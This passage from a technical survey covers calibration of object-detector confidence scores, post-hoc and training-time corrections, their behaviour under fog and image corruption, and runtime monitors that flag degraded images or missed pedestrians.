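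Real detectors can also become better calibrated as their accuracy falls. *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) tested Deformable DETR, a transformer detector that many calibration studies use. On corrupted copies of COCO photographs, its AP fell from 44.0 to 23.9, and its calibration error (D-ECE) fell from 12.8 to 10.8. DINO, a newer transformer detector, dropped from 49.0 to 27.3 AP, while its D-ECE fell from 15.5 to 13.2. Only the third detector tested, UP-DETR, became less well calibrated, with its D-ECE rising from 25.5 to 27.5.

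The self-aware benchmark gives a similar result for driving images. After correction, Faster R-CNN's LaECE was 9.5 on the uncorrupted test images and 7.2 on the corrupted ones, where it missed far more objects.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, proposed measures that count a missed object as one to which the detector gave a score of 0. The simplest adds up squared errors:

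QGC = Σ over hits (1 − s)² + Σ over false alarms s² + number of misses

In the pedestrian example, this gives 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 10 = 19.0 in clear weather and 18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 82 = 83.8 in fog. Nearly all of the fog total comes from misses, so the measure reflects the failure but provides little information about the confidence scores in fog.

Tuning a detector only to lower D-ECE or LaECE can also make it worse. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, point out that a detector can lower both errors by discarding nearly all its boxes. Their alternative averages the error over real objects and gives the maximum penalty for any object without a box. LaECE also improved when Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of 0, because each box was certain to be wrong and 0 was therefore the correct score. *A comprehensive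 review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this sensitivity to low-scoring boxes as a disadvantage of LaECE. Evaluators therefore usually discard low-scoring boxes before measuring the error.

It is better to treat recall and calibration as separate requirements, as Deshmukh and colleagues do in their formal definition of a detector that works in new surroundings. Their definition requires that the share of objects covered by candidate boxes fall by no more than a set amount, and that calibration error stay below a limit.

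A detector that meets both requirements may still fail without first becoming uncertain. Calibration is measured over groups of boxes in one set of conditions, while the warning margin is measured on a single object as conditions worsen. A pedestrian's score can go from 0.9 straight to no box without affecting D-ECE.

### Correcting scores after training

Post-hoc correction uses a function to improve each confidence score without changing the detector. To fit the function, an engineer runs the detector on held-out images, marks each output box right or wrong, and chooses the function that best predicts those results from the scores.

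Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature T. It converts each score s to a logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5, positive above that and negative below. It then divides the logit by T and converts the result back to a score. For example, a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1.10 and the score 0.75. The engineer picks the T that gives the lowest total penalty on the held-out boxes. A correct box adds −ln(s) to the penalty and a wrong one adds −ln(1 − s), where s is now the corrected score. In a detector whose class scores add up to 1, T divides all the class logits before the detector converts them to probabilities.

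A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it, but a score of exactly 0.5 stays the same at any temperature. If only 31% of the boxes with a score of 0.5 are correct, changing the temperature therefore can't correct their score.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

corrected score = σ(a × logit + b)

Here σ is the function that turns a logit back into a score. The engineer fits a and b together in the same way. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.31.

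| Raw score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −0.8 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Isotonic regression corrects scores without assuming a particular curve. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) defines it as the non-decreasing function with the smallest mean squared error. Suppose five boxes have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their results are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. The second and third results are out of order because the box with the higher score was wrong. The procedure replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it. With thousands of boxes, the result is a step function, and each new score takes the value of the step it falls on.

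The staircase fitted by isotonic regression can follow any rising relation between scores and results, but it needs more data than a curve with one or two parameters. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the method's calibration error shrinks towards zero as the amount of fresh data grows. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the proved bound on this error takes 64 times as many examples.

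None of these corrections can add a box or reverse the order of two boxes of the same class, although isotonic regression may give two boxes the same score. A false alarm that ranked above a real pedestrian will therefore never rank below it, and average precision will hardly change.

### What a correction does to the warning

Temperature scaling can still widen the range of severities over which the score is uncertain. In the earlier logistic example with k = 1, the score at severity s is σ(4 − s), which falls from 0.7 to 0.3 between severities 3.15 and 4.85. With T = 2, the score becomes σ((4 − s)/2), which falls from 0.7 to 0.3 between severities 2.31 and 5.69. The uncertain range is now about 3.4 units wide, twice as wide as before, but the score still crosses 0.5 at severity 4.

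A system that discards boxes below 0.5 therefore loses the object at the same severity as before, but the warning starts earlier, so the margin between warning and loss grows from 0.85 to 1.69 units of severity. For the car in the thickening fog bank, where severity rises by one unit every two seconds, the warning comes 3.4 seconds before the loss instead of 1.7.

But the correction adds no information. Corrected scores of 0.3 and 0.7 correspond to raw scores of 0.16 and 0.84, so the engineer could have left the scores alone and set the uncertain range at 0.16 to 0.84. Either way, boxes with raw scores between 0.70 and 0.84 now trigger warnings on clear images too. Fitting a temperature does give a reason to choose that range, because the corrected scores are closer to the boxes' real chances of being correct.

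Platt scaling also changes the severity at which the score crosses 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.8, the score reaches 0.5 at severity 2.4, and the uncertain range runs from 0.71 to 4.09. If the operating threshold stays at 0.5, the system discards the object at a much lower severity than before, and the better-calibrated detector misses more pedestrians than the original did. So the engineer has to choose a new threshold after correcting the scores.

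### Training for calibrated scores

Researchers have also tried to make detectors produce calibrated scores in the first place. During training, a program adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. A calibration method can add a second term to it. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, give the general form:

total loss = detection loss + λ × mean of |sᵢ − yᵢ|

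Here sᵢ is a box's score, yᵢ measures how correct the box is, and λ weights the second term. A wrong box with a score of 0.9 adds more to the loss than one with a score of 0.5, so training reduces confident errors.

Cal-DETR, a method by Munir and colleagues, estimates uncertainty from the decoder layers of a transformer detector. These layers refine each candidate in sequence, and each can give its own class logits. The method calculates the variance u of a logit across the layers and treats higher variance as a sign of greater uncertainty. It then multiplies the final logit by 1 − tanh(u), which is 1 when every layer gives the same logit and approaches 0 as the variance grows. If the final logit is 3 and the variance is 0.5, the logit shrinks to 1.6 and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.83.

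A second step counters overconfident training labels, which assign each object 100% to one class. For every candidate matched to a real object, the method mixes 90% of the candidate's logits with 10% of the average logits of all matched candidates in the image, and softens the label in the same proportions. An extra loss term then penalises the network if it remains fully certain about the mixture.

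On COCO, this lowered Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 12.8 to 8.4, compared with 11.0 for scaling the logits alone and 9.5 for mixing alone. D-ECE also fell from 10.8 to 8.9 on corrupted COCO images and from 19.5 to 11.9 on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with synthetic fog. Calibration improved in the fog with little gain in detection accuracy, as AP rose only from 17.3 to 17.6.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse in the same tests, raising D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 to 14.2. But Munir and colleagues had fitted the temperature on Objects365, a different collection of photographs.

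### The 2024 re-examination

Kuzucu and colleagues argued that much of the apparent advantage of training-time methods came from how researchers had tested them. The most direct evidence concerns the images used to fit the correction. They fitted isotonic regression to Deformable DETR twice, once on Objects365 and once on held-out COCO images, and tested both versions on other COCO images:

| Method | D-ECE on COCO |
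|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on Objects365 | 14.2 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on COCO | 1.3 |

The same technique therefore did either worse than no correction or far better than Cal-DETR, depending only on the photographs used to fit it. Platt scaling fitted on COCO did slightly better still, at 0.9.

They also objected to the choice of threshold. Earlier studies usually measured D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.3 but AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, so the two metrics described different sets of boxes. A threshold of 0.3 also suits some detectors better than others. Of five detectors, one had the worst D-ECE at 0.3 and the best at 0.7. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at a threshold of 0.3 but did worse at all the others, even when the temperature was fitted on Objects365.

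Finally, some of the baseline detectors had not trained long enough. Cityscapes has about 3,000 training images, a fortieth as many as COCO, yet earlier studies had used the COCO training schedule for both. With longer training on larger images, the D-ECE of plain Deformable DETR on Cityscapes fell from 13.8 to 2.9. The D-ECE of Cal-DETR, which was meant to improve on Deformable DETR, fell from 8.4 to 4.0 and was then the higher of the two.

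In their own tests, Kuzucu and colleagues fit a separate correction for each class, using only boxes that score above a first threshold so that hundreds of near-zero scores don't dominate the fit. They then choose a second threshold for the corrected scores. They measure accuracy with LRP, an error from 0 to 100 that combines false alarms, misses and loosely fitting boxes. The table gives LaECE0 for Deformable DETR, with the corrections fitted only on uncorrupted images from COCO or Cityscapes. Lower is better.

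| Test images | No correction | Cal-DETR | Platt | Isotonic | LRP with isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 57.2 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 71.5 |
| Objects365 photographs | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 72.0 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 56.8 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 80.5 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 69.5 |

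A correction fitted on clear images still helped on corrupted ones, but less. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression cut the calibration error by more than half on uncorrupted images and by less than a quarter on corrupted ones. In synthetic fog, the error after correction was 10.0, compared with 9.0 in clear air, while LRP, a measure of detection error, rose from 56.8 to 69.5. The scores therefore stayed nearly as trustworthy even though detection got much worse. On the Objects365 photographs, which differ in content as well as appearance, both corrections slightly raised LaECE0, although the average gap between each box's score and its IoU fell from 35.8 to 33.3.

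Whether a low D-ECE is the right goal also depends on what the engineer wants a score to mean. The isotonic correction that reached a D-ECE of 1.3 had a LaECE of 15.7, worse than the 13.2 with no correction. Fitting the correction for LaECE instead lowered LaECE to 8.9, but D-ECE was then 10.2.

Isotonic regression reduced calibration error on COCO for all 14 detectors in the study, from a range of 10.6–34.4 LaECE0 to 6.7–8.9. Co-DETR was the best calibrated after correction, but it still missed 22.7% of the objects in ordinary photographs.

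### Later results and detectors prompted with text

Work from 2026 mostly supports post-hoc correction. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that it greatly reduced calibration error for every model and dataset covered, and that isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling. The paper mainly studies errors in hand-drawn labels, which also affect calibration. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian, a correct box on that pedestrian counts as a false alarm, and the correction learns to lower scores that were right.

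Zhang and Su found a related problem in infrared drone images, where a person may fill a box only 4 pixels wide and 12 tall. A box that sits 2 pixels too far right and 1 too low has an IoU of just 0.30. A training-time loss based on IoU therefore lowers the scores of boxes that are clearly on the person. In their tests, this loss made calibration worse than using no calibration loss, at every level of contrast between people and background. They replaced IoU with a measure based on the distance between box centres and the difference in box sizes, which gives the same displaced box 0.87. This produced a lower calibration error than the IoU version, and adding isotonic regression lowered it further. Training-time methods may therefore still be useful where the definition of a correct box causes the problem.

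When a detector accepts class names as text, its confidence scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) ran Grounding DINO on the same large objects with different prompts. The mean score was 0.403 with specific prompts such as "a dog" and 0.194 with "an object". In a study of plant detection, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), the same object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. The best thresholds in the same study ranged from 0.10 for OWLv2 to 0.41 for SAM3.

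A correction fitted with one prompt may be wrong for the next. With suitable fitting data, correction works on text-prompted detectors as it does on others. Kuzucu and colleagues reduced calibration error (LaECE0) on COCO from 13.0 to 7.7 for GLIP and from 13.8 to 7.7 for Grounding DINO.

Object size also affects the scores. In Soon and Hsieh's tests, Grounding DINO gave small objects a mean score of 0.180 and large ones 0.520. Finding half the small objects would require a threshold of 0.129, compared with 0.476 for large ones. The scores were too low at every size, especially for small objects, whereas older detectors are commonly overconfident. A distant pedestrian's score can therefore fall in or below the uncertain range even in clear air.

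Soon and Hsieh correct the scores separately for each size group, which raises a small object's score of 0.18 to about 0.26. This roughly halved the calibration error for small objects, from 0.102 to 0.047. In images with both small and large objects, the share of small objects detected in the ten highest-scoring boxes rose from 0.347 to 0.415. But average precision over the combined ranking fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the correction also moved false alarms up the ranking.

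### Why a correction fitted on clear images can fail

A post-hoc correction is a fixed function of the score, so if it turns 0.8 into 0.7 on clear images, it does the same in fog, at night and with mud on the lens. The correction remains valid in fog if high scores become rarer but boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct as often as before. This happened in the pedestrian example, where fog reduced the number of boxes but left precision unchanged. If fog changes how often those boxes are correct, the correction is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the score alone.

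In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone-search tests, a correction fitted on clear images would have failed badly under strong water glare. On clear images, nearly all the boxes above their Faster R-CNN's threshold of 0.96 were correct, so the correction would have barely changed the scores. Under strong glare, almost half the boxes were false, but their scores would have stayed near 0.96.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Query2Uncertainty* with detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around road users. They fitted corrections on clean data and applied them to data with ten kinds of corruption at three severities. The table gives D-ECE, where a box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the real object's.

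| Correction, fitted on clean data | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, one for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, one per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic per class, with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Even the best ordinary correction lost much of its accuracy on corrupted data. The camera detector's error more than doubled and the lidar detector's nearly quadrupled, though both stayed well below what they were without correction. Cal-DETR's training method did not help the camera detector, whose error on clean data was 9.3 with it and 8.6 without. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's uneven mix of classes and to the fact that the method was developed for two-dimensional detection.

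The last row is the paper's own method. It estimates how closely the detector's internal description of an object matches those of correctly detected training objects, and combines this familiarity with the raw score before fitting the isotonic regression. An unfamiliar-looking box can then get a lower corrected score than a familiar one with the same raw score. Under corruption, the gain over ordinary isotonic regression was only about 0.2 points. The gain was larger when the correction was fitted on data from Boston and tested on data from Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

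More elaborate corrections can make the labels themselves less accurate. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested corrections for semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, on noisy, blurred and foggy Cityscapes images. Under strong corruption, one correction that could alter the labels changed 11.1% of them and lowered the overlap with the true regions to 57.7 out of 100. With another correction, which kept the original labels, the overlap stayed at 68.2. Averaging several models did not reliably repair calibration.

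### Fitting on degraded images

If the problem is that the fitting images were all clear, an obvious remedy is to include degraded ones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) traces this idea to a 2021 proposal to alter the held-out images at random before fitting the correction. The review calls for more evidence on real-world changes, since much of the testing has used synthetic corruptions.

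A correction fitted on a mix of conditions is right on average but can be wrong for each condition. Suppose that boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct 83% of the time in clear weather and 53% of the time in fog. A correction fitted on equal numbers of both turns 0.8 into 0.68, which is 15 points too low in clear weather and 15 points too high in fog. With nine clear boxes for every foggy one, the overall precision is 80%, so the correction leaves the score at 0.8. D-ECE on the mixture is then zero, even though the score is 27 points too high in fog.

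Küppers and colleagues found the same effect with box size. When they measured an SSD detector's calibration separately by box width and height, its error was 11.4. A correction based on the score alone reduced the error only to 10.7, while one that also used width and height reduced it to 4.7.

Fitting a separate correction for each condition would solve the problem in the weather example. The score of 0.8 would become 0.83 in clear weather and 0.53 in fog, which puts the foggy box in the uncertain range. The system then has to recognise fog at run time, and the engineer needs labelled images for each condition and probably for each severity, since thin and dense fog may need different corrections. The 2025 review also describes training a model to predict the right temperature for each new set of conditions, which avoids choosing from a fixed list. Setting thresholds per weather condition,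 which a later section covers, also requires the system to tell conditions apart.

A more accurate correction can also remove a warning that the image is degraded. In the street image from the first section, fog lowered pedestrian B's score from 0.81 to 0.46. Suppose that boxes with a score of 0.46 in such fog prove correct 81% of the time. An accurate fog correction then raises B's score back to 0.81. If it also raises pedestrian C's score from 0.31 to 0.55, both pass the 0.5 threshold again. Recall rises from 0.20 back to 0.60, and the false alarm on the post box returns too. But B's score no longer reflects the fog, and pedestrian E still has no box. A system that relied on the scores alone would have less reason to slow down than it did before the correction.

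## Warning signals beyond the confidence score

In the street example, pedestrian E never had a box, so correcting the scores could not have produced a warning about that person. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, gives the same reason that confidence alone is not enough to reveal misses.

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) also traces misses to five mechanisms, each a failure of a different component of the detector. The mix of mechanisms differed significantly between benchmark photographs and images from robots for both Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector RetinaNet. A warning signal that works on a benchmark may therefore depend on the wrong component on a robot.

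Researchers have looked for warnings in disagreement between repeated predictions, in an image's few most confident boxes, in the condition of the image, and in examples of the detector's past failures.

### Disagreement between repeated predictions

A detector that runs once gives one score per box. If several slightly different versions process the same image, the amount they disagree is a second warning signal. A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off a random selection of its internal values on each pass. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) brought dropout sampling to object detection to reject unfamiliar objects. *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (Deepshikha and Srijith, 2021) adapted it to YOLO by switching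 off whole blocks of neighbouring values.

Suppose four passes give a faint pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for person, with the rest going to background. The average is 0.5, the same as if every pass had given 0.5. To tell these cases apart, a system can subtract the average entropy of the passes from the entropy of their average:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

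When the passes alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, this difference is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37. When they all give 0.5, it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The difference is called mutual information, and it measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a driving-simulator study in which mutual information was a promising sign of forthcoming crashes. The network in that study steered the car directly from images and did not output boxes.

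Before comparing boxes from different passes, the system must decide which ones belong to the same object. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (2018) examines this grouping, and *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) compares ways of merging the boxes of an ensemble. Grouping can hide the most useful evidence of trouble, which is that some passes draw no box, so the system has to count those passes too. If only three of ten passes draw a box on a pedestrian, with scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the scores barely differ even though the other seven passes missed the pedestrian.

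Disagreement between versions can reveal a miss, but only if at least one of them finds the object. Detectors with different structures tend to succeed on different objects, as *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) points out. That paper combined an ensemble with dropout and got better uncertainty estimates than with the ensemble alone. But in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's darkest images, none of three quite different detectors found anyone, so an ensemble of the three would have agreed that the scene was empty. Running ten passes also takes roughly ten times the computation of one, which may be more than a car or drone has available.

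### A variance for each box edge

A variance network needs only one pass to predict a position μ and a variance σ² for each edge of a box. The variance is large when the edge could plausibly lie elsewhere. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that this variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, while dropout and ensembles capture epistemic uncertainty.

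The usual training loss for an edge whose true position is x is the negative log-likelihood:

loss = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

If the predicted edge is 4 pixels off, the loss is 8.0 for σ = 1, 1.9 for σ = 4 and 3.0 for σ = 20, so the network does best when σ matches its typical error. But Harakeh and Waslander (2021) showed in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* that training with this loss can lead to widely spread predictions whether or not the box is right. They got narrower and better calibrated predictions with the energy score, which is the average distance between the true box and boxes drawn at random from the prediction, minus half the average distance between pairs of those random boxes.

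A planner can use edge variance to estimate how far a pedestrian might extend into the road, but it is a weak sign of whether the image is degraded. Becker and colleagues tested nine variance-predicting detectors on clean and corrupted COCO photographs, averaging each measure over the three most confident boxes in an image. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The spread of Faster R-CNN's box edges reached 51.7% at severity 1 and 64.9% at severity 5.

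For one version of DETR, a measure of edge spread fell from 45.8% at severity 1 to 31.5% at severity 5. A value below 50% means the signal is reversed, so this detector was usually more certain of its box edges in the corrupted images. This may be because the boxes that still rank highest in a badly corrupted image are the easy ones, but a rule that warned when variance was high would have failed whatever the cause.

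### The most confident boxes in an image

A system also needs an uncertainty value for the whole image, and Oksuz and colleagues found that a useful one can be calculated from ordinary confidence scores. They define a box's uncertainty as 1 minus its score and average the three lowest uncertainties in the image. In the street example, the top three boxes score 0.92, 0.81 and 0.64 on the clear image, so the image's uncertainty is (0.08 + 0.19 + 0.36)/3 = 0.21. In fog they score 0.70, 0.46 and 0.40, and the image's uncertainty rises to 0.48. The system rejects the image if its uncertainty exceeds a limit.

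The average includes low-scoring boxes that are later discarded, so an image where nothing scores well gets an uncertainty near 1. A detector that finds nothing can therefore still trigger a warning. But this measure doesn't distinguish an empty street from one hidden by mud on the lens.

Averaging over more boxes makes the signal worse. Detectors often output up to 100 boxes for a few objects, and most are noise. For Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, AUROC for recognising images without known objects was 94.1% with the top three boxes, 84.1% with the average of all boxes, and 20.9% with their sum. Edge variances did worse than scores here too, at 85.0% to 87.7%.

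The self-aware benchmark, parts of which earlier sections used, tests this ability along with accuracy and calibration. It has two versions. For everyday scenes, the detectors train on COCO and face test photographs from Objects365. For driving, they train on nuImages and face BDD100K. The test images fall into groups with different rules:

| Test images, in each version | Number | Correct decision |
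|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted, with known objects | 45,000 | accept |
| The same images at corruption severity 1 | 45,000 | accept |
| The same images at corruption severity 3 | 45,000 | accept |
| The same images at corruption severity 5 | 45,000 | accept or reject |
| No object of any known class | 110,000 | reject |

Each corrupted image has one of the 15 standard corruptions, chosen at random. Oksuz and colleagues allow rejection at severity 5 because such images may not contain enough evidence for reliable detection. At severities 1 and 3, a rejection lowers the detector's score.

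An engineer choosing the rejection limit may lack test images that are free of known objects. Oksuz and colleagues made some by blacking out every labelled object in their validation photographs. For Faster R-CNN on everyday scenes, choosing the limit with these images gave the accept-or-reject decision a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 83.2% when the limit was set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

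On everyday scenes, all four detectors separated images with and without known objects at an AUROC of 94.1% to 94.8%, but most of the images without known objects were easy to distinguish. AUROC was above 99% on close-up photographs of house numbers but only about 84% to 86% on everyday photographs from the same source as the ordinary test images. Uncertainty rose with corruption severity, and average precision was lower among images with higher uncertainty.

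The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages, an average that a single low value pulls down sharply. The best detector on everyday scenes, Deformable DETR, scored 88.9% for accepting and rejecting images, 41.7% for its detections on uncorrupted images and 29.6% for those on corrupted ones. The two detection scores combine accuracy with LaECE, the calibration error that takes box fit into account. The overall result is:

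3 / (1/88.9 + 1/41.7 + 1/29.6) = 43.5%

The best driving detector, ATSS, reached 44.7%. These low totals come mostly from missed objects and loose boxes, since detectors scored by far the highest on the accept-or-reject part. But that part only measures whether a detector recognises images without known objects. A detector could do well on it while accepting a photograph in which it misses half the pedestrians.

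### Measuring the condition of the image

Becker and colleagues use a monitor that estimates how far an image departs from normal conditions, without using the detector's boxes. They attach a small branch to the early and middle layers of an ordinary detector. These layers turn the image into maps of features such as edges and textures. The branch condenses several of the maps into a short list of numbers that gives a position on a sphere.

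They then train the branch in the following way:

1. Make up a random recipe of degradations, such as blur followed by noise and compression.
2. Apply the same recipe to two photographs of different scenes.
3. Adjust the branch to bring the two positions closer together and move them away from the positions of images with other recipes.
4. Add harder examples by cropping the centre of each degraded image and enlarging it, which costs resolution. Training must keep these apart from the uncropped images.

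The branch is trained contrastively on pairs of photographs that show different scenes, so it can only bring a pair's representations together by responding to how the images are degraded rather than what they show. This training needs no degradation labels or examples of detection failures.

Halfway through training, Becker and colleagues begin to average the positions of clean images into a prototype, μ, which represents normal conditions. For a new image at position z, the warning score is the cosine distance:

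S = 1 − z·μ

If an image's vector z points in the same direction as the prototype μ, z·μ is 1 and the score is 0. If z·μ is 0.3, the score is 0.7. An engineer sets the alarm limit using clean images, for example so that 5% of them trigger a false warning. A new camera may need a new limit.

The table compares how well the monitor and other signals distinguish clean COCO photographs from ones with a mixture of corruptions. All values are AUROC percentages.

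| Warning signal | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the clean prototype | 88.6 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 95.3 | 97.1 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 85.4 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 74.7 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| GRAM, a test for unfamiliar detector features | 63.9 | 71.9 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| Confidence of the top three boxes, RetinaNet | 52.9 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 69.7 | 77.7 |

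The confidence row shows the detector whose scores did best at severity 5. With the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, these scores missed 90% of degraded images at severity 1 and 53% at severity 5. The distance monitor missed 26% and 9%. The classifier in the second row used the same features and degraded images as the monitor, so access to degraded training data explains much, but not all, of the monitor's advantage over the confidence scores.

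The monitor adds only 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 that YOLOv10 takes on a powerful graphics card. It also worked on other scenes without further training, separating clean from corrupted images in KITTI, a set of driving scenes, with scores of 94.2% to 98.5%. It has to remain separate from the detector, because detection accuracy fell when Becker and colleagues trained one network for both jobs. A good detector should respond to a pedestrian the same way with or without noise, while the monitor has to respond to the noise.

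Natural weather was harder. On photographs from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of winter driving, AUROC was 77.4% for dense fog, 78.8% for heavy rain and 68.9% for heavy snow. Adding synthetic weather to the training recipes raised these to 81.5%, 86.7% and 71.9%. On another dataset, AUROC was 91.0% for dense fog but only 51.3% for light snow, close to guessing. Becker and colleagues had removed ambiguous scenes, such as wet roads without visible rain, from some of the test sets, so ordinary bad weather may be harder still.

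Some synthetic changes also went unrecognised. For one toolkit's darkening effect, AUROC stayed between 48.9% and 50.6% at the first four levels, then jumped to 98.1% at the fifth. This monitor would therefore give no warning of gradual darkening until late. The first four levels may not harm detection, but the earlier low-light results show that some detectors quickly start to miss people in the dark.

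The distance also doesn't reliably measure how bad the conditions are. The average distance rose with every step in severity for only five of 19 standard corruptions. For Gaussian noise, it tended to fall as severity increased, although all the noisy images were easy to tell from clean ones. A system can therefore use the distance to detect that conditions have changed, but an image twice as far from the prototype isn't necessarily twice as bad.

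### Why the two confidence results agree

Confidence reached an AUROC of 94% in one benchmark and 53% to 78% in another because the two studies compared different kinds of images, although both averaged over the top three boxes. Oksuz and colleagues, who reported the 94%, compared images containing known objects with images containing none. A picture of a house number contains little that resembles a car or a person, so a detector trained on those objects gives it only low scores.

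Becker and colleagues compared clean photographs with corrupted copies that contain the same objects. Suppose a street has seven pedestrians, three of them close to the camera. Blur may cause the detector to miss the four distant ones while the near ones keep scores of 0.9. The average of the top three scores stays the same, although recall falls from 1.00 to 0.43. As the corruption gets stronger, even the near pedestrians become harder to detect, which fits the rise in AUROC from 52.9% to 77.7%.

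The studies also use opposite criteria at severity 1. Oksuz and colleagues penalise a detector for rejecting the image, while Becker and colleagues count it as an error if the monitor does not recognise the image as corrupted. If a mild corruption leaves every detection intact, steady confidence is correct for a detector but counts as a failure for a degradation monitor. The low 52.9% therefore shows only that confidence is a poor way to recognise mild corruption, not that the confidence scores were wrong for the detections at severity 1.

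### Predicting missed objects

Another group of methods records where the detector fails on labelled images and trains a second model to recognise similar cases. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, did this for traffic signs, using the sign detector's internal features. When the second model was set to flag 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct on both a Belgian and a German dataset. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, developed a similar predictor for detectors whose internal features are not accessible.

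Zimmermann and colleagues predict whether YOLOv8 has missed anyone in an image. Their monitor combines the detector's features with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled photographs. Two small networks convert the features and the description into lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the lists point in similar directions when YOLOv8 has found every person and in different directions when it has missed someone, so a large angle between them serves as the warning.

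On ordinary COCO photographs, this method reached an AUROC of 92.9% for recognising images with a missed person. Three tests for unfamiliar features, including GRAM, scored only 52.5% to 54.3%. When the alarm limit was set to reject 5% of images with no missed people, the share of people detected in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. Another sensor or a human still has to find the people in the rejected images.

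Part of this success may come from recognising crowds. The test photographs contain four people on average, and missing any one of them makes the whole image count as a failure. If YOLOv8 found each person independently with a probability of 0.643, it would find everyone in 64% of images with one person but in only 3% of those with eight. A monitor that only estimated the number of people would therefore predict failures with some success. Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare their monitor with one like this, though they acknowledge that the all-or-nothing label may be too coarse.

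The comparison with GRAM is also uneven, as they point out, because GRAM had no examples of failures to learn from. A simpler network that used the same labels and both sets of features raised recall in accepted images to 83.7%, almost as much as the full method. A network that used only DINO's description reached 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining failure labels with the detector's own features, and little from measuring the angle.

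The gain was smaller in rain, snow and fog. The monitor raised recall in accepted images from 66.1% to 71.4%, while the tests for unfamiliar features raised it to at most 68.3%. The monitor cut misses in accepted images by 57% on ordinary photographs but by only 16% in bad weather, when a driver most needs it. It also requires a second large network to process each image.

### Predicting accuracy frame by frame

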